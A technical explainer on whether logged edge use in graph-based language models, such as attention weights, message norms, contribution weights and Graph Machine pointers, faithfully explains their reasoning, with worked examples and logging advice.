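# Tracing edge use in graph-based language models as an explanation of their reasoning

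## Graph-based language models and what would count as an explanation

In a graph-based language model, some or all of the information moves along the edges of an explicit graph. Each node in the graph holds a vector, which is a list of numbers representing a word, an entity or an artificial neuron, depending on the model. An edge is a directed link along which information can pass from one node to another. Most language models today are Transformers, in which information can pass to each word from every other word that the model's design allows. A graph-based model has fewer routes, and one can record how much each route carried during a particular run. This record is an edge trace, and researchers have offered edge traces as explanations of how models reason. Whether a trace explains anything depends partly on how the model works and partly on what the reader wants to know.

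### One question drawn as a graph

*Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2018) starts with a question from WikiHop, a dataset for testing whether a system can combine facts from several documents. The question is which country Thorildsplan is in, and the candidate answers include Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Italy. One document describes Thorildsplan as a small park in Stockholm, and another describes Stockholm as the capital of Sweden.

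A simple drawing of this has four nodes in a row:

Thorildsplan — Stockholm (document 1) — Stockholm (document 2) — Sweden

The outer links join names that occur in the same document, and the middle link joins two mentions of the same name. Each link stands for two directed edges, one each way. Suppose every node starts with a vector for its own name only. Each layer of the model then updates all four nodes at once, and each node receives messages only from its direct neighbours. After one layer, the Stockholm node in document 1 contains information about the park. After two layers, the Stockholm node in document 2 does too, because it receives the updated vector from the Stockholm node in document 1. The information reaches the Sweden node at the third layer. De Cao and colleagues give the general rule that L layers carry information along paths of up to L + 1 nodes.

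The edge into Sweden is used at every layer, but it can carry information about the park only at the third. A trace that records one number for that edge without identifying the layer mixes up messages with quite different contents.

### The update in symbols

The general name for this scheme is message passing, and a network that works this way is a graph neural network. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, splits a layer's update into three steps. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at node $i$ after $\ell$ layers and $N_i$ for the set of its neighbours. Then

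$$m_{ij} = \psi(h_i^{\ell}, h_j^{\ell}), \qquad m_i = \bigoplus_{j \in N_i} m_{ij}, \qquad h_i^{\ell+1} = \phi(h_i^{\ell}, m_i).$$

The function $\psi$ computes the message from node $j$ to node $i$. The operator $\bigoplus$ pools the messages using an operation that ignores the order of the neighbours, such as a sum, mean or maximum. The function $\phi$ combines the pooled message with the node's current vector. Both $\psi$ and $\phi$ are usually small neural networks learned in training. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) also gives $\psi$ a description of the edge, which lets a model treat "same document" differently from "same name".

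Edge traces mostly come from models that use attention, where the layer computes a weight for each message. It multiplies each node's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The weight on the message from $j$ to $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j' \in N_i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})},$$

and the message is the weighted value, $\alpha_{ij} v_j$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ scores how well the receiver's query matches the sender's key. The rest of the formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. (Most models also divide the scores by the square root of the vectors' length, which Joshi leaves out.)

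Suppose that, for the Stockholm node in document 2, its namesake has a score of 2 and Sweden has a score of 1. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 12 and 11 would produce the same weights, because the weights depend only on the difference between the scores. Sweden has a single neighbour in the drawing, so the weight on its incoming edge is 1 whatever the score. A high weight can therefore simply reflect that a node has few neighbours.

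Real models run several such computations in parallel in each layer. Each is an attention head with its own matrices, so an edge has one weight per head per layer. The scoring function also varies between models. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the original graph attention network, which concatenates the two transformed vectors and passes them through a small learned function instead of taking a dot product, then applies the same softmax.

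There is one more term, and it is easy to forget when looking at a picture of edges. In Joshi's version of the graph attention network the full update is

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = h_i^{\ell} + \sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

The first term on the right is the residual connection, which carries a node's own vector from one layer to the next without using an edge to another node. The weights sum to one whether the messages are large or tiny relative to $h_i^{\ell}$, so they don't measure how much the node changed. De Cao and colleagues use a learned gate for a purpose similar to that of the residual connection. The gate lets a node stop taking in its neighbours' messages once it has the information needed for the answer. A Transformer layer also passes each node's vector separately through a multi-layer perceptron, and tracing edges does not capture this computation. According to Joshi, the perceptron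 has many more learned parameters than the attention mechanism.

### Why a Transformer is also a graph network

Only the set $N_i$ in the attention formula refers to the graph. Replacing it with the set of all tokens in the text (a token is a word or a piece of one) gives the Transformer's attention formula. Joshi concludes that a Transformer is message passing on a complete graph, in which every token is a neighbour of every other. Word order comes in separately, through positional encodings, which hint at each token's position.

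Conversely, a Transformer's attention becomes that of a graph attention network when every pair of tokens not joined by an edge gets zero weight and the softmax runs only over the remaining pairs. *Graph Attention Networks* (2017) introduced this design and described it as masked self-attention.

An edge trace and a matrix of Transformer attention weights are the same sort of object, but they differ in how many routes there are and in who chose them. The difference in number is large. In models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Hou (2026) calculates in *Graph Machine* that this averages (n + 1)/2 positions per token in a text of n tokens. For 4,096 tokens, that makes about 8.4 million weights per head in every layer, more than anyone would read one by one.

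Attention seems able to act as message passing in practice when a model has hints about the graph. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model, whose attention had a built-in bias towards the graph's structure, to predict whether two nodes of a small artificial graph belong to the same connected component. Many heads came to imitate message passing, with higher weights inside a cluster of nodes and weights near zero between unconnected parts. The evidence is qualitative and comes from an artificial task, so it shows that heads can behave this way but not that they usually do.

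Without such hints, a model may not learn to follow the links in the original graph. El and colleagues trained small attention models of one or two layers on seven datasets of papers, encyclopedia articles and web pages. When every node could draw on every other, the routes the models learned did not tend to follow the original citations and hyperlinks. On datasets where linked pages often belong to different classes, different model designs reached similar accuracy by different routes. These were not language models, but the result is a reason to doubt that a dense model given the same nodes would rediscover the links a person would draw.

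Nearly all language models are dense, even though the two designs are so close. Joshi attributes this mostly to hardware, because current chips multiply large dense matrices very efficiently and are much slower at gathering messages along scattered edges.

### What the edges join

Researchers have put graphs into language models in at least four ways, and a trace covers something different in each.

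Some systems pair a text encoder with a second network that passes messages over a knowledge graph, a store of facts whose nodes are entities and whose edges are relations between them. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) adds the question to the graph as an extra node, runs five layers of message passing over up to 200 entities, and scores each answer using both the graph and the text encoder's vector. That vector contributes to the score directly, without passing along any edge.

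A graph can also join words or mentions within the text, as in Entity-GCN, the model that De Cao and colleagues built for WikiHop. Unlike the row of four nodes, its graph has nodes only for mentions of the question's subject and of the candidate answers, so Stockholm, which is not a country, would have none. Thorildsplan and Sweden occur in different documents under different names, so the model joins them with a "complement" edge, which links any two nodes that no other relation links. These edges make the graph in effect complete, so a single layer can carry information directly from Thorildsplan to Sweden.

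Stockholm can still affect the answer, because the starting vectors come from ELMo, an earlier language model that reads the text around each mention. The vector for Thorildsplan may already reflect its location in Stockholm before any messages pass between nodes. Under these rules, a trace could show a heavy edge from Thorildsplan to Sweden without showing Stockholm, the city that connects them.

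Other systems give a language model a graph as special tokens. In the usual method, described in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a graph encoder turns the graph into vectors, a learned projector maps these into the space of the model's word vectors, and the resulting graph tokens go into the prompt with the instruction. G-Retriever averages its node vectors into one such token and also includes the same graph in the prompt as text. The encoder uses the edges to produce graph tokens before the language model runs, so tracing that use shows only how the tokens were made.

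That may be of very little use. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that G-Retriever's tokens were almost the same for every input. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was between 0.985 and 0.998 in every set-up. In the standard set-up, swapping in the token from another example lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points, within the paper's two-point allowance for noise. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that six models of this general design relied heavily on text.

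Finally, the edges can lie inside the language model's layers, joining tokens or neurons. In Hou's Graph Machine, each token stores weighted pointers to other tokens and revises them from layer to layer. Three quarters of the layers use only the few positions the pointers select, and the rest use ordinary dense attention.

### The claim that the most-used edges show the reasoning

The idea of using edges to explain a model's output is about as old as graph attention. *Graph Attention Networks* showed a graph with thicker lines for higher attention weights, summed over eight heads and both directions, and described interpreting these weights as a promising subject for later work.

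Yasunaga and colleagues went further and tried to interpret their model's "reasoning process" this way. They searched outward from the question node along the edges with the highest weights. In one example the path led to "elevator" and "basement", from both to "building", and then to "office building", the model's answer. In their formula the weights on the edges leaving a node sum to one, so the path follows the direction in which messages travel.

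The edge weights are the numbers by which the model multiplied its messages, so a correct record of them is a correct record of part of the computation. Presenting the path from "elevator" to "office building" as an explanation makes a stronger claim. It implies that the answer would have been different, or at least less certain, without the messages along that path. It also assumes that nothing else had a comparable influence through another route, such as the text encoder's vector or the residual connections.

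An edge trace also encourages readers to take the node labels at face value. A node keeps the label "building", but after a few layers its vector is a mixture of everything that has reached it, including parts of the question. The step from "building" to "office building" makes sense to a person because of what the words mean, but the edge's weight doesn't show whether the message carried that meaning.

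Newer designs are presented with stronger claims about interpretability. Hou calls the stored edges of Graph Machine "highly self-interpretable" but leaves their interpretation to future work. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretability as an inherent feature of a language model whose nodes are neurons. Neither description is enough to determine whether a particular trace explains a particular answer.

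### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

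The park question shows how easily this could happen with edges. De Cao and colleagues point out that WikiHop does not guarantee that a question requires information from more than one sentence. A model might therefore pick Sweden because the place names look Swedish, or because Sweden was a common answer in training, and still put high weights on the path from Thorildsplan through Stockholm to Sweden. That trace would convince almost anyone because it is how a person would answer, so human approval of it is no evidence that the model reasoned that way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

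They are equally wary of claims that a model is interpretable by design, and test them the same way as any other claim. Attention was once thought to be interpretable by design, until work in 2019 cast doubt on this.

Giving each edge a score raises another problem. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heat maps, which colour the input by importance, assume that different parts contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse this assumption, and it clearly fails for a chain of edges. In the row of four nodes, removing any one of the three links stops all information about the park from reaching Sweden, so there is no good answer to which link contributed most.

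Jacovi and Goldberg still think faithful explanations are worth pursuing. They argue that every explanation simplifies and so will go wrong on some input, and they propose asking how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and every test relies on a proxy for it. Sun also compared several ways of highlighting a text. Weighted pairs of phrases, the form closest to an edge, did best on most measures. Even so, there was a trade-off between agreement with human annotators' highlights and one test of faithfulness, which checks whether removing the highlighted text lowers the model's confidence.

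### What a developer, an auditor and a user need

Faithfulness matters most to a developer debugging a model. Aglionby and Teufel (2022) say in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering* that an explanation's plausibility is useful only if the explanation is faithful. An accurate trace is valuable to a developer even if it looks absurd, because the absurdity is a sign that something in the model may need to change. If the model reached the answer "Sweden" through an unrelated Swedish town, the developer wants to see that town and the layer and head where it entered.

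A list of the strongest edges is not enough for an auditor, who has to check someone else's account. The auditor also needs to know what the trace leaves out (dense layers, a separate text encoder, residual connections) and to have enough access to change the edges and see whether the answer changes. It also helps if nobody could have chosen the scores after the run. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) presents a graph encoder with this advantage. Its output is a sum over nodes, so the run itself produces an importance score for each node. However, the language model that follows the encoder also receives the graph as text, and the scores do not cover that input.

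Users mostly want to decide whether to rely on an answer. Sun treats how well an explanation helps them do this as a separate quality, utility. In a study Sun contributed to, people checking a model's verdicts on factual claims generally regarded the underlying evidence as the most reliable thing to go by. For the park question, that evidence would be the two sentences about Thorildsplan and Stockholm, which a user can check without knowing anything about nodes or weights.

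Judging traces by whether they help users can be misleading, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. Their hypothetical system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon make better decisions with it, though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, since persuasion is only one purpose of explanations and may not be the user's. Users who see a trace should at least be told whether anyone has tested it against the model or whether it only looks right.

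## Recording how much each edge is used in one run

To test a trace, one must first choose how to measure each edge's use. The obvious measures are the edge's attention weight, the size of the message it carried, and how often the model selected it. These measures often give different results, sometimes different enough to change which edge ranks highest.

### Attention weight and message size

The attention weight is the easiest number to record because the model already computes it, but an edge delivers a message equal to that weight multiplied by a vector, so the vector's length matters too. Suppose a node has two incoming edges with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and their vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4. The first message then has length 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the second has length 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The first edge has four times the weight of the second, but its message is half as long.

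Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring messages in this way and called it norm-based analysis (the norm of a vector is its length). Leaving out a constant term, their measure for the edge from node $j$ to node $i$ is

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j\|,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ and $v_j$ are the weight and value vector as before, and $W_O$ is the output projection, a learned matrix that maps a head's result back into the space of the node's own vector. The length has to be taken after this projection, because the projection can stretch one vector and shrink another.

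Kobayashi and colleagues tried the measure on BERT, a language model from 2018, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Other researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very high weights on the marker that separates two passages, and that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these high weights mostly multiplied short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the marker, against −0.06 for ordinary words.

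Lengths also varied among ordinary words, though less systematically. The typical spread within a head was about 22 per cent of the average length, but in the most variable head the lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66, so the eightfold gap in the example above is plausible. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, whereas the weights had almost no relation to how common a word was. In a German–English translation model, matching words by message length instead of weight reduced the error rate in the best layer, measured against human word alignments, from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent. Because the comparison is with human alignments, this result is better evidence that the measure gives sensible-looking links than that it is faithful to the model.

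Researchers now call a token that draws high weight but contributes little content an attention sink. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to pass on must still give its weight to some token. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which deals with another family of language models, gives the arithmetic behind the small contribution. A head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the vectors' lengths. If a node gives 0.9 of its attention to a vector of length 0.1 and the other 0.1 to vectors of length 1, the output's length is at most 0.19. The residual connection then carries the node's old vector forward almost unchanged.

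### Messages that cancel

Length has a gap of its own, because two long messages pointing in opposite directions can cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the measure:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\|W_O v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\, \cos(o_i, W_O v_j).$$

Here $o_i$ is the sum of the messages arriving at node $i$. The cosine is 1 for a message pointing in the same direction as that sum, 0 for one at right angles to it, and −1 for one pointing in the opposite direction. The contributions to a node always sum to 1, but individual contributions can be negative.

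The contributions of the two messages of length 0.4 and 0.8 depend on their directions, even when the weights and lengths stay the same. If the messages point the same way, their contributions are one third and two thirds. If they are at right angles, the contributions are 0.2 and 0.8. If they point in opposite directions, the sum has length 0.4 and the contributions are −1 and 2, which fairly describes the shorter message cancelling half of the longer one.

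Cunningham and Cirone tested the measures on four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. They ranked tokens by each measure, removed the messages from the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens by setting them to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. On a set of maths word problems, ranking by contribution did best at every removal rate, ranking by weight did worst, and direction added more than length did. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, for tokens other than the first, attention weight alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in contribution. Weight and length accounted for 58 per cent, and weight and direction for 83 per cent.

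The main tests did not remove attention sinks. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed too, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once. They treat this as a distortion, since sinks carry no meaning of their own. But in LLaMA-3.1-8B, shrinking the value vector of the first token, a sink, towards zero made predictions steadily worse, even though this token received 0.708 of the attention on average and made up only 0.142 of the contribution. Its vector points somewhat against those of the other tokens, and the proposed explanation is that it cancels the drift from many small weights. A low contribution therefore doesn't prove that an edge can be removed without harm.

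These averages should be read with caution because the paper lists exactly the same figures for a three-billion-parameter model, which may be a copying error. In the one-billion-parameter model, taking direction into account raised the first token's share from 0.147 to 0.243. Weight overstates the first token in every row, but the size of the correction is less certain.

### How often the model selects an edge

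Some models first pick a limited set of positions for each token and then run attention over only those. This gives a yes-or-no record for every possible edge, so one can count how often each position is picked.

In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model of this kind from the Chinese company Meituan. A small scoring network, the indexer, rates the earlier tokens, and each token attends to 2,048 positions. They gave the model a prompt of about 6,000 tokens that contained 78 lines in the same format and ended with a question that one of the lines answered. In one of the later layers, the question's tokens selected 58 per cent of the tokens in the answer line, against an average of 22 per cent across lines. Within the answer line, they selected the key and the value, the two parts that matter for the answer, more often than the rest.

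This is encouraging for selection counts, though it comes from a single prompt. The counts still need careful interpretation, because the model in this case study always selects the first 16 positions and the latest 1,024, whatever they contain. Zan and colleagues therefore had to leave the recent window out of their count. Layers also come in pairs that share one selection, so a position that appears in both layers of a pair was selected only once.

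A position can also be selected but hardly used. In the layer with the 58 per cent figure, only 62 per cent of the selected positions were among the 2,048 with the highest weights under dense attention, yet the selected positions together held 95 per cent of the total weight. The other 38 per cent of the selections therefore held at most about 5 per cent of the weight between them.

*LISA* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the 256 positions that another indexer selected in two randomly chosen examples. Most were recent tokens, and the rest included punctuation and attention sinks. The paper describes these examples as illustrative and leaves a larger comparison to later work. A selection count of zero is the most informative, because a position that a head did not select sent nothing directly through that head. High counts mean little until they are compared with those of other tokens at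 a similar distance.

### The Graph Machine, step by step

All these measures apply to the Graph Machine and its stored pointers. Hou introduced the design in August 2026 with a version that solves Sudoku puzzles, and followed with a version for language in September.

In the language version, each token stores 16 to 32 slots. A slot holds two or four token positions (edge indices) and a weight for each (edge weights), and the weights in a slot sum to one. Hou calls the whole slot an edge, but in the sense used so far, each weighted position is a separate edge. "Pointer" is therefore a safer word for a weighted position. A pointer runs from the token that reads to the token it reads from. Content travels the other way, which is easy to get wrong when drawing a trace.

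Initially, a token's slots point to itself and to the tokens just before it. Near the beginning of a text there are too few earlier tokens, so the spare slots all point to the first position, where Hou puts a padding token to receive them. A trace may therefore show heavy use of edges to a token with no content.

Each sparse layer first mixes the slots. Each new slot is an average of the old ones, in proportions set by the token's own vector. The model then keeps the positions with the highest weights and rescales those weights to sum to one. Suppose one slot has weights of 0.4 on position 0 and 0.6 on position 3, and another has 0.8 on position 2 and 0.2 on position 3. An equal average gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to positions 0, 2 and 3. If there is room for only two, position 0 drops out and the others rise to 0.5 each, leaving no trace of position 0 in the result. The model also raises the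 weights to learned powers before and after averaging, which sharpens or flattens them. With a power of 2, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.94 and 0.06.

Next comes referral, in which a token follows a pointer to a second token and takes over one of that token's pointers. The weights multiply along the way. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are matrices holding the mixed pointers for the first and second hop, with one row per token, the new pointers are

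$$A' = \text{Sparsify}(A_1 A_2),$$

where Sparsify keeps the largest entries in each row and rescales them. The models in the experiments repeat this up to six times per sparse layer.

Finally, sparse edge attention moves the content. The model mixes the slots once more, this time into one short list of two or four positions for each key-value head (a set of keys and values that several attention heads may share). It then computes a score for each position from the query and the key, and combines the score with the pointer's weight:

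$$a_{ij} \propto w_{ij} \exp(s_{ij}), \qquad s_{ij} = \tau\, \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the mixed edge weight, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $\tau$ is a learned factor that sets how much the query–key score counts. The symbol ∝ means the model rescales the results to sum to one over the listed positions.

Either the edge weight or the final weight could therefore be taken as the measure of how much the model used an edge. The two can disagree. For example, if two pointers have edge weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and scores of 0 and 2, then 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, which rescale to final weights of about 0.35 and 0.65. The first pointer is four times as strong as the second by edge weight, but the second is nearly twice as strong as the first by final weight.

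Both numbers are correct. The edge weight measures how strongly the stored graph favoured a route before the layer compared the query with the keys. The final weight multiplied the message, so claims about which content moved should use that weight together with the message's size. If the first message were three times as large as the second, the order would change again.

After attention, the model writes some of the retrieved positions and their final weights back into the slots. Hou calls this realignment. A pointer in a later layer may therefore come from content matching in an earlier layer rather than from pointer-following.

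### Results with language

Hou took the design of Qwen3-0.6B, a small Transformer, and replaced 21 of its 28 layers with sparse ones, in a repeating pattern of two sparse layers, one dense layer and one sparse layer. Hou trained every model from scratch on 15.7 billion tokens of educational web text. For each key-value head, the sparse layers retrieved only 2 or 4 positions from a sequence of 4,096.

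The ordinary Transformer ended with a test loss of 2.587 (lower is better). The best model retrieving two positions ended 0.014 higher, which means its perplexity was about 1.4 per cent higher. The best model retrieving four ended 0.003 lower. All the models started from the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the loss varies between runs, and the 0.003 difference could easily be noise. Documents averaged only about 1,000 tokens, with several packed into one sequence, so "2 of 4,096" also somewhat overstates the achievement.

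Referral seems to help. With 24 slots and two retrieved positions, the model without referral ended with a loss 0.040 above the Transformer's, and three referral steps per layer cut the gap to 0.014. Referral also added about 100 million parameters, so part of the gain may come from size. However, parameter count was a poor predictor of loss across the models.

The result is partly encouraging for anyone who wants to read traces, because a model can do nearly as well when most of its layers have very few routes. But every version kept its seven dense layers, and we can't tell from a low loss whether the information needed for a particular answer went through the pointers.

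### What referral and dense layers hide

The question about Thorildsplan can also be asked with both facts in one text, which mentions Stockholm first with Thorildsplan and then with Sweden. If Sweden has a pointer of weight 0.9 to the second mention of Stockholm, and that mention has a pointer of weight 0.8 to the first, referral gives Sweden a direct pointer to the first mention with a weight of 0.72 before rescaling. If the first mention points to Thorildsplan with a weight of 0.9, another referral gives Sweden a pointer to Thorildsplan with a weight of about 0.65.

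When attention then runs, content passes directly from Thorildsplan to Sweden. A trace of that layer correctly records this message as one heavy edge, but it doesn't show Stockholm. Sweden would not have obtained its pointer to Thorildsplan without Stockholm's pointers. Stockholm's tokens passed on an address, but not necessarily any content. A trace of messages alone can't distinguish this case from one in which Sweden pointed to Thorildsplan for an unrelated reason.

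The intermediate steps also cannot be recovered from the new pointer, because each entry of $A_1 A_2$ is a sum over every intermediate token. A weight of 0.5 may come from a single route or from two routes whose weights, 0.5 × 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.4, add up to 0.5. After three referral steps, one pointer can be the sum of many chains, each made of up to eight of the layer's initial pointers.

Dense layers cause a different kind of loss, because from the third layer onwards every token may contain information from any earlier token, whether or not a pointer ever joined them. A trace of the sparse layers might show a chain from Thorildsplan through Stockholm to Sweden when the third layer had already carried the relevant information across in one step. With four positions per head, the sparse layers account for less than one per cent of the model's possible links. In some versions the dense layers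 also supply pointers directly, because the model copies the eight positions with the highest dense weights into the pool of slots before mixing.

### What has been read from Graph Machine traces so far

The first paper, about Sudoku, contains the closest thing to an interpretability experiment on the Graph Machine. Each of the 81 cells is a node with eight edges, which initially point only to the cell itself and its immediate neighbours. Hou recorded the pointers, scores and final weights at every layer of one trained model and drew them as heat maps, focusing on the centre cell of the top-left box and on 16 puzzles.

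The maps show how that cell comes to have edges covering its row, column and box, the three groups in which digits may not repeat. In the first layer, it builds the edge covering its box from its neighbours' edges. It gets the edge covering its row through the cell in the middle of the row, which has extended its own edge to cover one, two and then four cells in each direction. The finished edge doesn't show that it came through the middle cell, so Hou could trace it only because the log included the referral weights of every layer.

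This is a good demonstration of what a detailed log makes possible, but it is an incomplete test of faithfulness because nobody removed an edge from the trained model to see whether its answer changed. A separate model trained without referral solved 1.8 per cent of the puzzles, against 86.0 per cent with it. This shows that referral is useful to the design, but not that a given pointer mattered in a given puzzle. A person checking a trace of these puzzles would also know to look for rows, columns and boxes, whereas text has no such short list of known relations to check a trace against.

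Hou did not test the claim that the language version's edges are highly self-interpretable, and as of early December 2026 nobody else appears to have published a test. Starting one would not be hard, because Hou has released the code and the trained models are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account name lintaihou.

### What to log

The log should separately record the values that go into each measure, because the final score alone isn't enough to recover them. The later steps (combining heads and layers, removing edges, and checking other routes) need different values.

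| Where | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Input, output scores for the main candidate answers, model version, numerical precision | Repeating the run with an edge changed |
| Each layer | Every node's vector before and after, and the separate updates from attention and from the multi-layer perceptron | Seeing how much of a node's vector came through edges |
| Each head | Receiver, sender, query–key score and final weight for every edge | Separating the graph's preference from content matching |
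| Each message | Length after the output projection, and cosine with the layer's total attention update | Spotting sinks and messages that cancel |
| Each selection step | Positions selected, which of them are automatic, and which layer made the selection | Counting decisions once and setting a baseline |
| Graph Machine slots | Stored and mixed positions and weights, the middle token of each referral, weight dropped by sparsifying, and the origin of each slot | Recovering paths that referral has shortened |
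| Dense layers | The same as for other heads, or the largest entries plus the total weight left out | Showing what could have bypassed the graph |

If the model multiplies its messages by learned gates, the log should also include the gate values, since a gate may scale all messages without filtering any. It is safer to save the message vectors, or the exact input and model needed to recompute them, than to save only the vectors' lengths. Lengths alone are not enough for combining heads, because messages from two heads can cancel each other out.

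A full log is large. A Graph Machine with 16 slots, four positions per slot and three referral steps evaluates up to about 66 million two-hop paths in a sequence of 4,096 tokens. It is usually enough to work back from the token that produces the answer, saving the edges into that token at the last layer, then the edges into their senders at the layer before, and so on. The set of senders grows quickly in dense layers, so any cut-off used to drop weak edges also belongs in the log.

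Fast attention code usually doesn't store the numbers that a trace needs. The code that Zan and colleagues use to train and serve their model never writes out the full weight matrix or an explicit record of the selection, so they recomputed both for their pictures with a slower, equivalent implementation. Anyone who does this should check that the slower version gives the same output. For each node and layer, the logged messages should also add up to the attention update that the model applied. If they don't, the log is missing a route or contains a weight recorded at the wrong stage.

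## Reading edges that join neurons instead of words

An edge in the Graph Machine joins two positions in a text, so a reader can see which words it connects. In the Dragon Hatchling, or BDH, the edges join artificial neurons, which have no labels. Kosowski and colleagues at the company Pathway released the design in September 2025. They call the edges synapses, after the connections between neurons in the brain, and their strengths are the model's running memory of the text. A record of how these strengths change is a kind of edge trace, but someone has to work out what a synapse stands for before the trace can help explain the model's reasoning.

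### How a synapse gets stronger

Each neuron has two activity levels, $x$ and $y$, which are never negative. For every token, each layer begins by spreading activity along fixed connections. If neuron $k$ has activity $y_k$ from the layer before, neuron $m$ updates its own level:

$$x_m \leftarrow x_m + \Big(\sum_k G^x_{mk}\, y_k\Big)^+$$

Training sets the weight $G^x_{mk}$, which is positive if $k$ excites $m$ and negative if $k$ inhibits $m$. The raised plus sign means a negative total counts as zero.

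The layer then retrieves what earlier tokens left in memory. Every active neuron $m$ sends its activity through its synapses, and neuron $k$ receives

$$a_k = \sum_m \sigma_{km}\, x_m,$$

where $\sigma_{km}$ is the strength of the synapse between them. After that, the synapse itself changes:

$$\sigma_{km} \leftarrow u\,(\sigma_{km} + y_k x_m).$$

The product $y_k x_m$ is above zero only if $k$ was active and then $m$ was active too, so a synapse strengthens when the neurons at its ends are active in turn. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. The factor $u$ is slightly below 1 and makes old entries fade. In the last step, the retrieved activity spreads along another set of fixed connections:

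$$y_j \leftarrow x_j \Big(\sum_k G^y_{jk}\, a_k\Big)^+$$

Because of the multiplication by $x_j$, a memory can only activate a neuron that is already active. The next layer then starts from the new $y$ values.

Suppose $y_k$ is 0.5 and $x_m$ then reaches 2, so the synapse grows by 1. If $u$ is 0.9 and nothing else changes, the synapse's strength is about 0.73 when the model uses it three tokens later. If $x_m$ is 1 at that point, neuron $k$ receives 0.73. Retrieval therefore runs from $m$ to $k$, although $k$ was active first. The paper's table of local rules swaps the two indices in the strengthening step, so the direction here follows the equations for the form that Kosowski and colleagues trained.

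Most of their models have eight layers. All layers share the same fixed weights, but each has its own synapse strengths, so a trace has to specify the layer as well as the two neurons.

### What is fixed, what changes and what the model stores

The weights $G^x$ and $G^y$ and the synapse strengths belong to edges between the same neurons, but only the strengths can serve as a trace of one run. They start at zero and depend entirely on what the model has processed so far, while the weights are the same for every text.

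Kosowski and colleagues trained the model in a tensor form, BDH-GPU, which suits graphics chips, rather than in this graph form. They estimate that this made their experiments 100 to 100,000 times cheaper and faster than experiments with designs they could train only on ordinary processors. BDH-GPU models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters performed about as well as Transformers based on GPT-2, a 2019 design, when both had the same size and training data.

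BDH-GPU stores the fixed weights between neurons as products of thin matrices, $G^x = D_x E$ and $G^y = D_y E$, and never writes them out in full. The encoder $E$ compresses the activities of all the neurons into 256 numbers, and the same encoder compresses the memory. The model in the synapse experiments has 49,152 neurons, and so about 2.4 billion possible synapses per layer, but its memory holds only 12.6 million numbers per layer. BDH-GPU in effect allows a synapse between every pair of neurons, whereas the graph form could restrict synapses to chosen pairs.

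Seeing individual synapses requires rebuilding them from the logged $x$ and $y$ values of every earlier token. In replies on the paper's Hugging Face page, Kosowski and colleagues recommend training BDH-GPU first and then computing the graph from its matrices and activity. The result is close to what the model used but not identical, because BDH-GPU also normalises each vector before storing it. The compression matters more, because many different sets of synapse strengths compress to the same 12.6 million numbers, and the model behaves the same way for all of them. A synapse strength is therefore a useful description of the memory, but the trained model doesn't store it.

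The design does have one clear advantage for tracing, because information from earlier tokens can reach the current one only through this memory. Unlike the Graph Machine, the design has no dense layers that let information bypass the memory.

### The developers' case

Kosowski and colleagues argue that the way BDH works makes it interpretable without a separate method of explanation. Neuron activity is never negative and is mostly zero, so few neurons take part in processing any one token. The memory belongs to particular pairs of neurons, so researchers can examine what a given pair has stored. They call this interpretability of state and say it goes beyond interpreting neurons or fixed weights.

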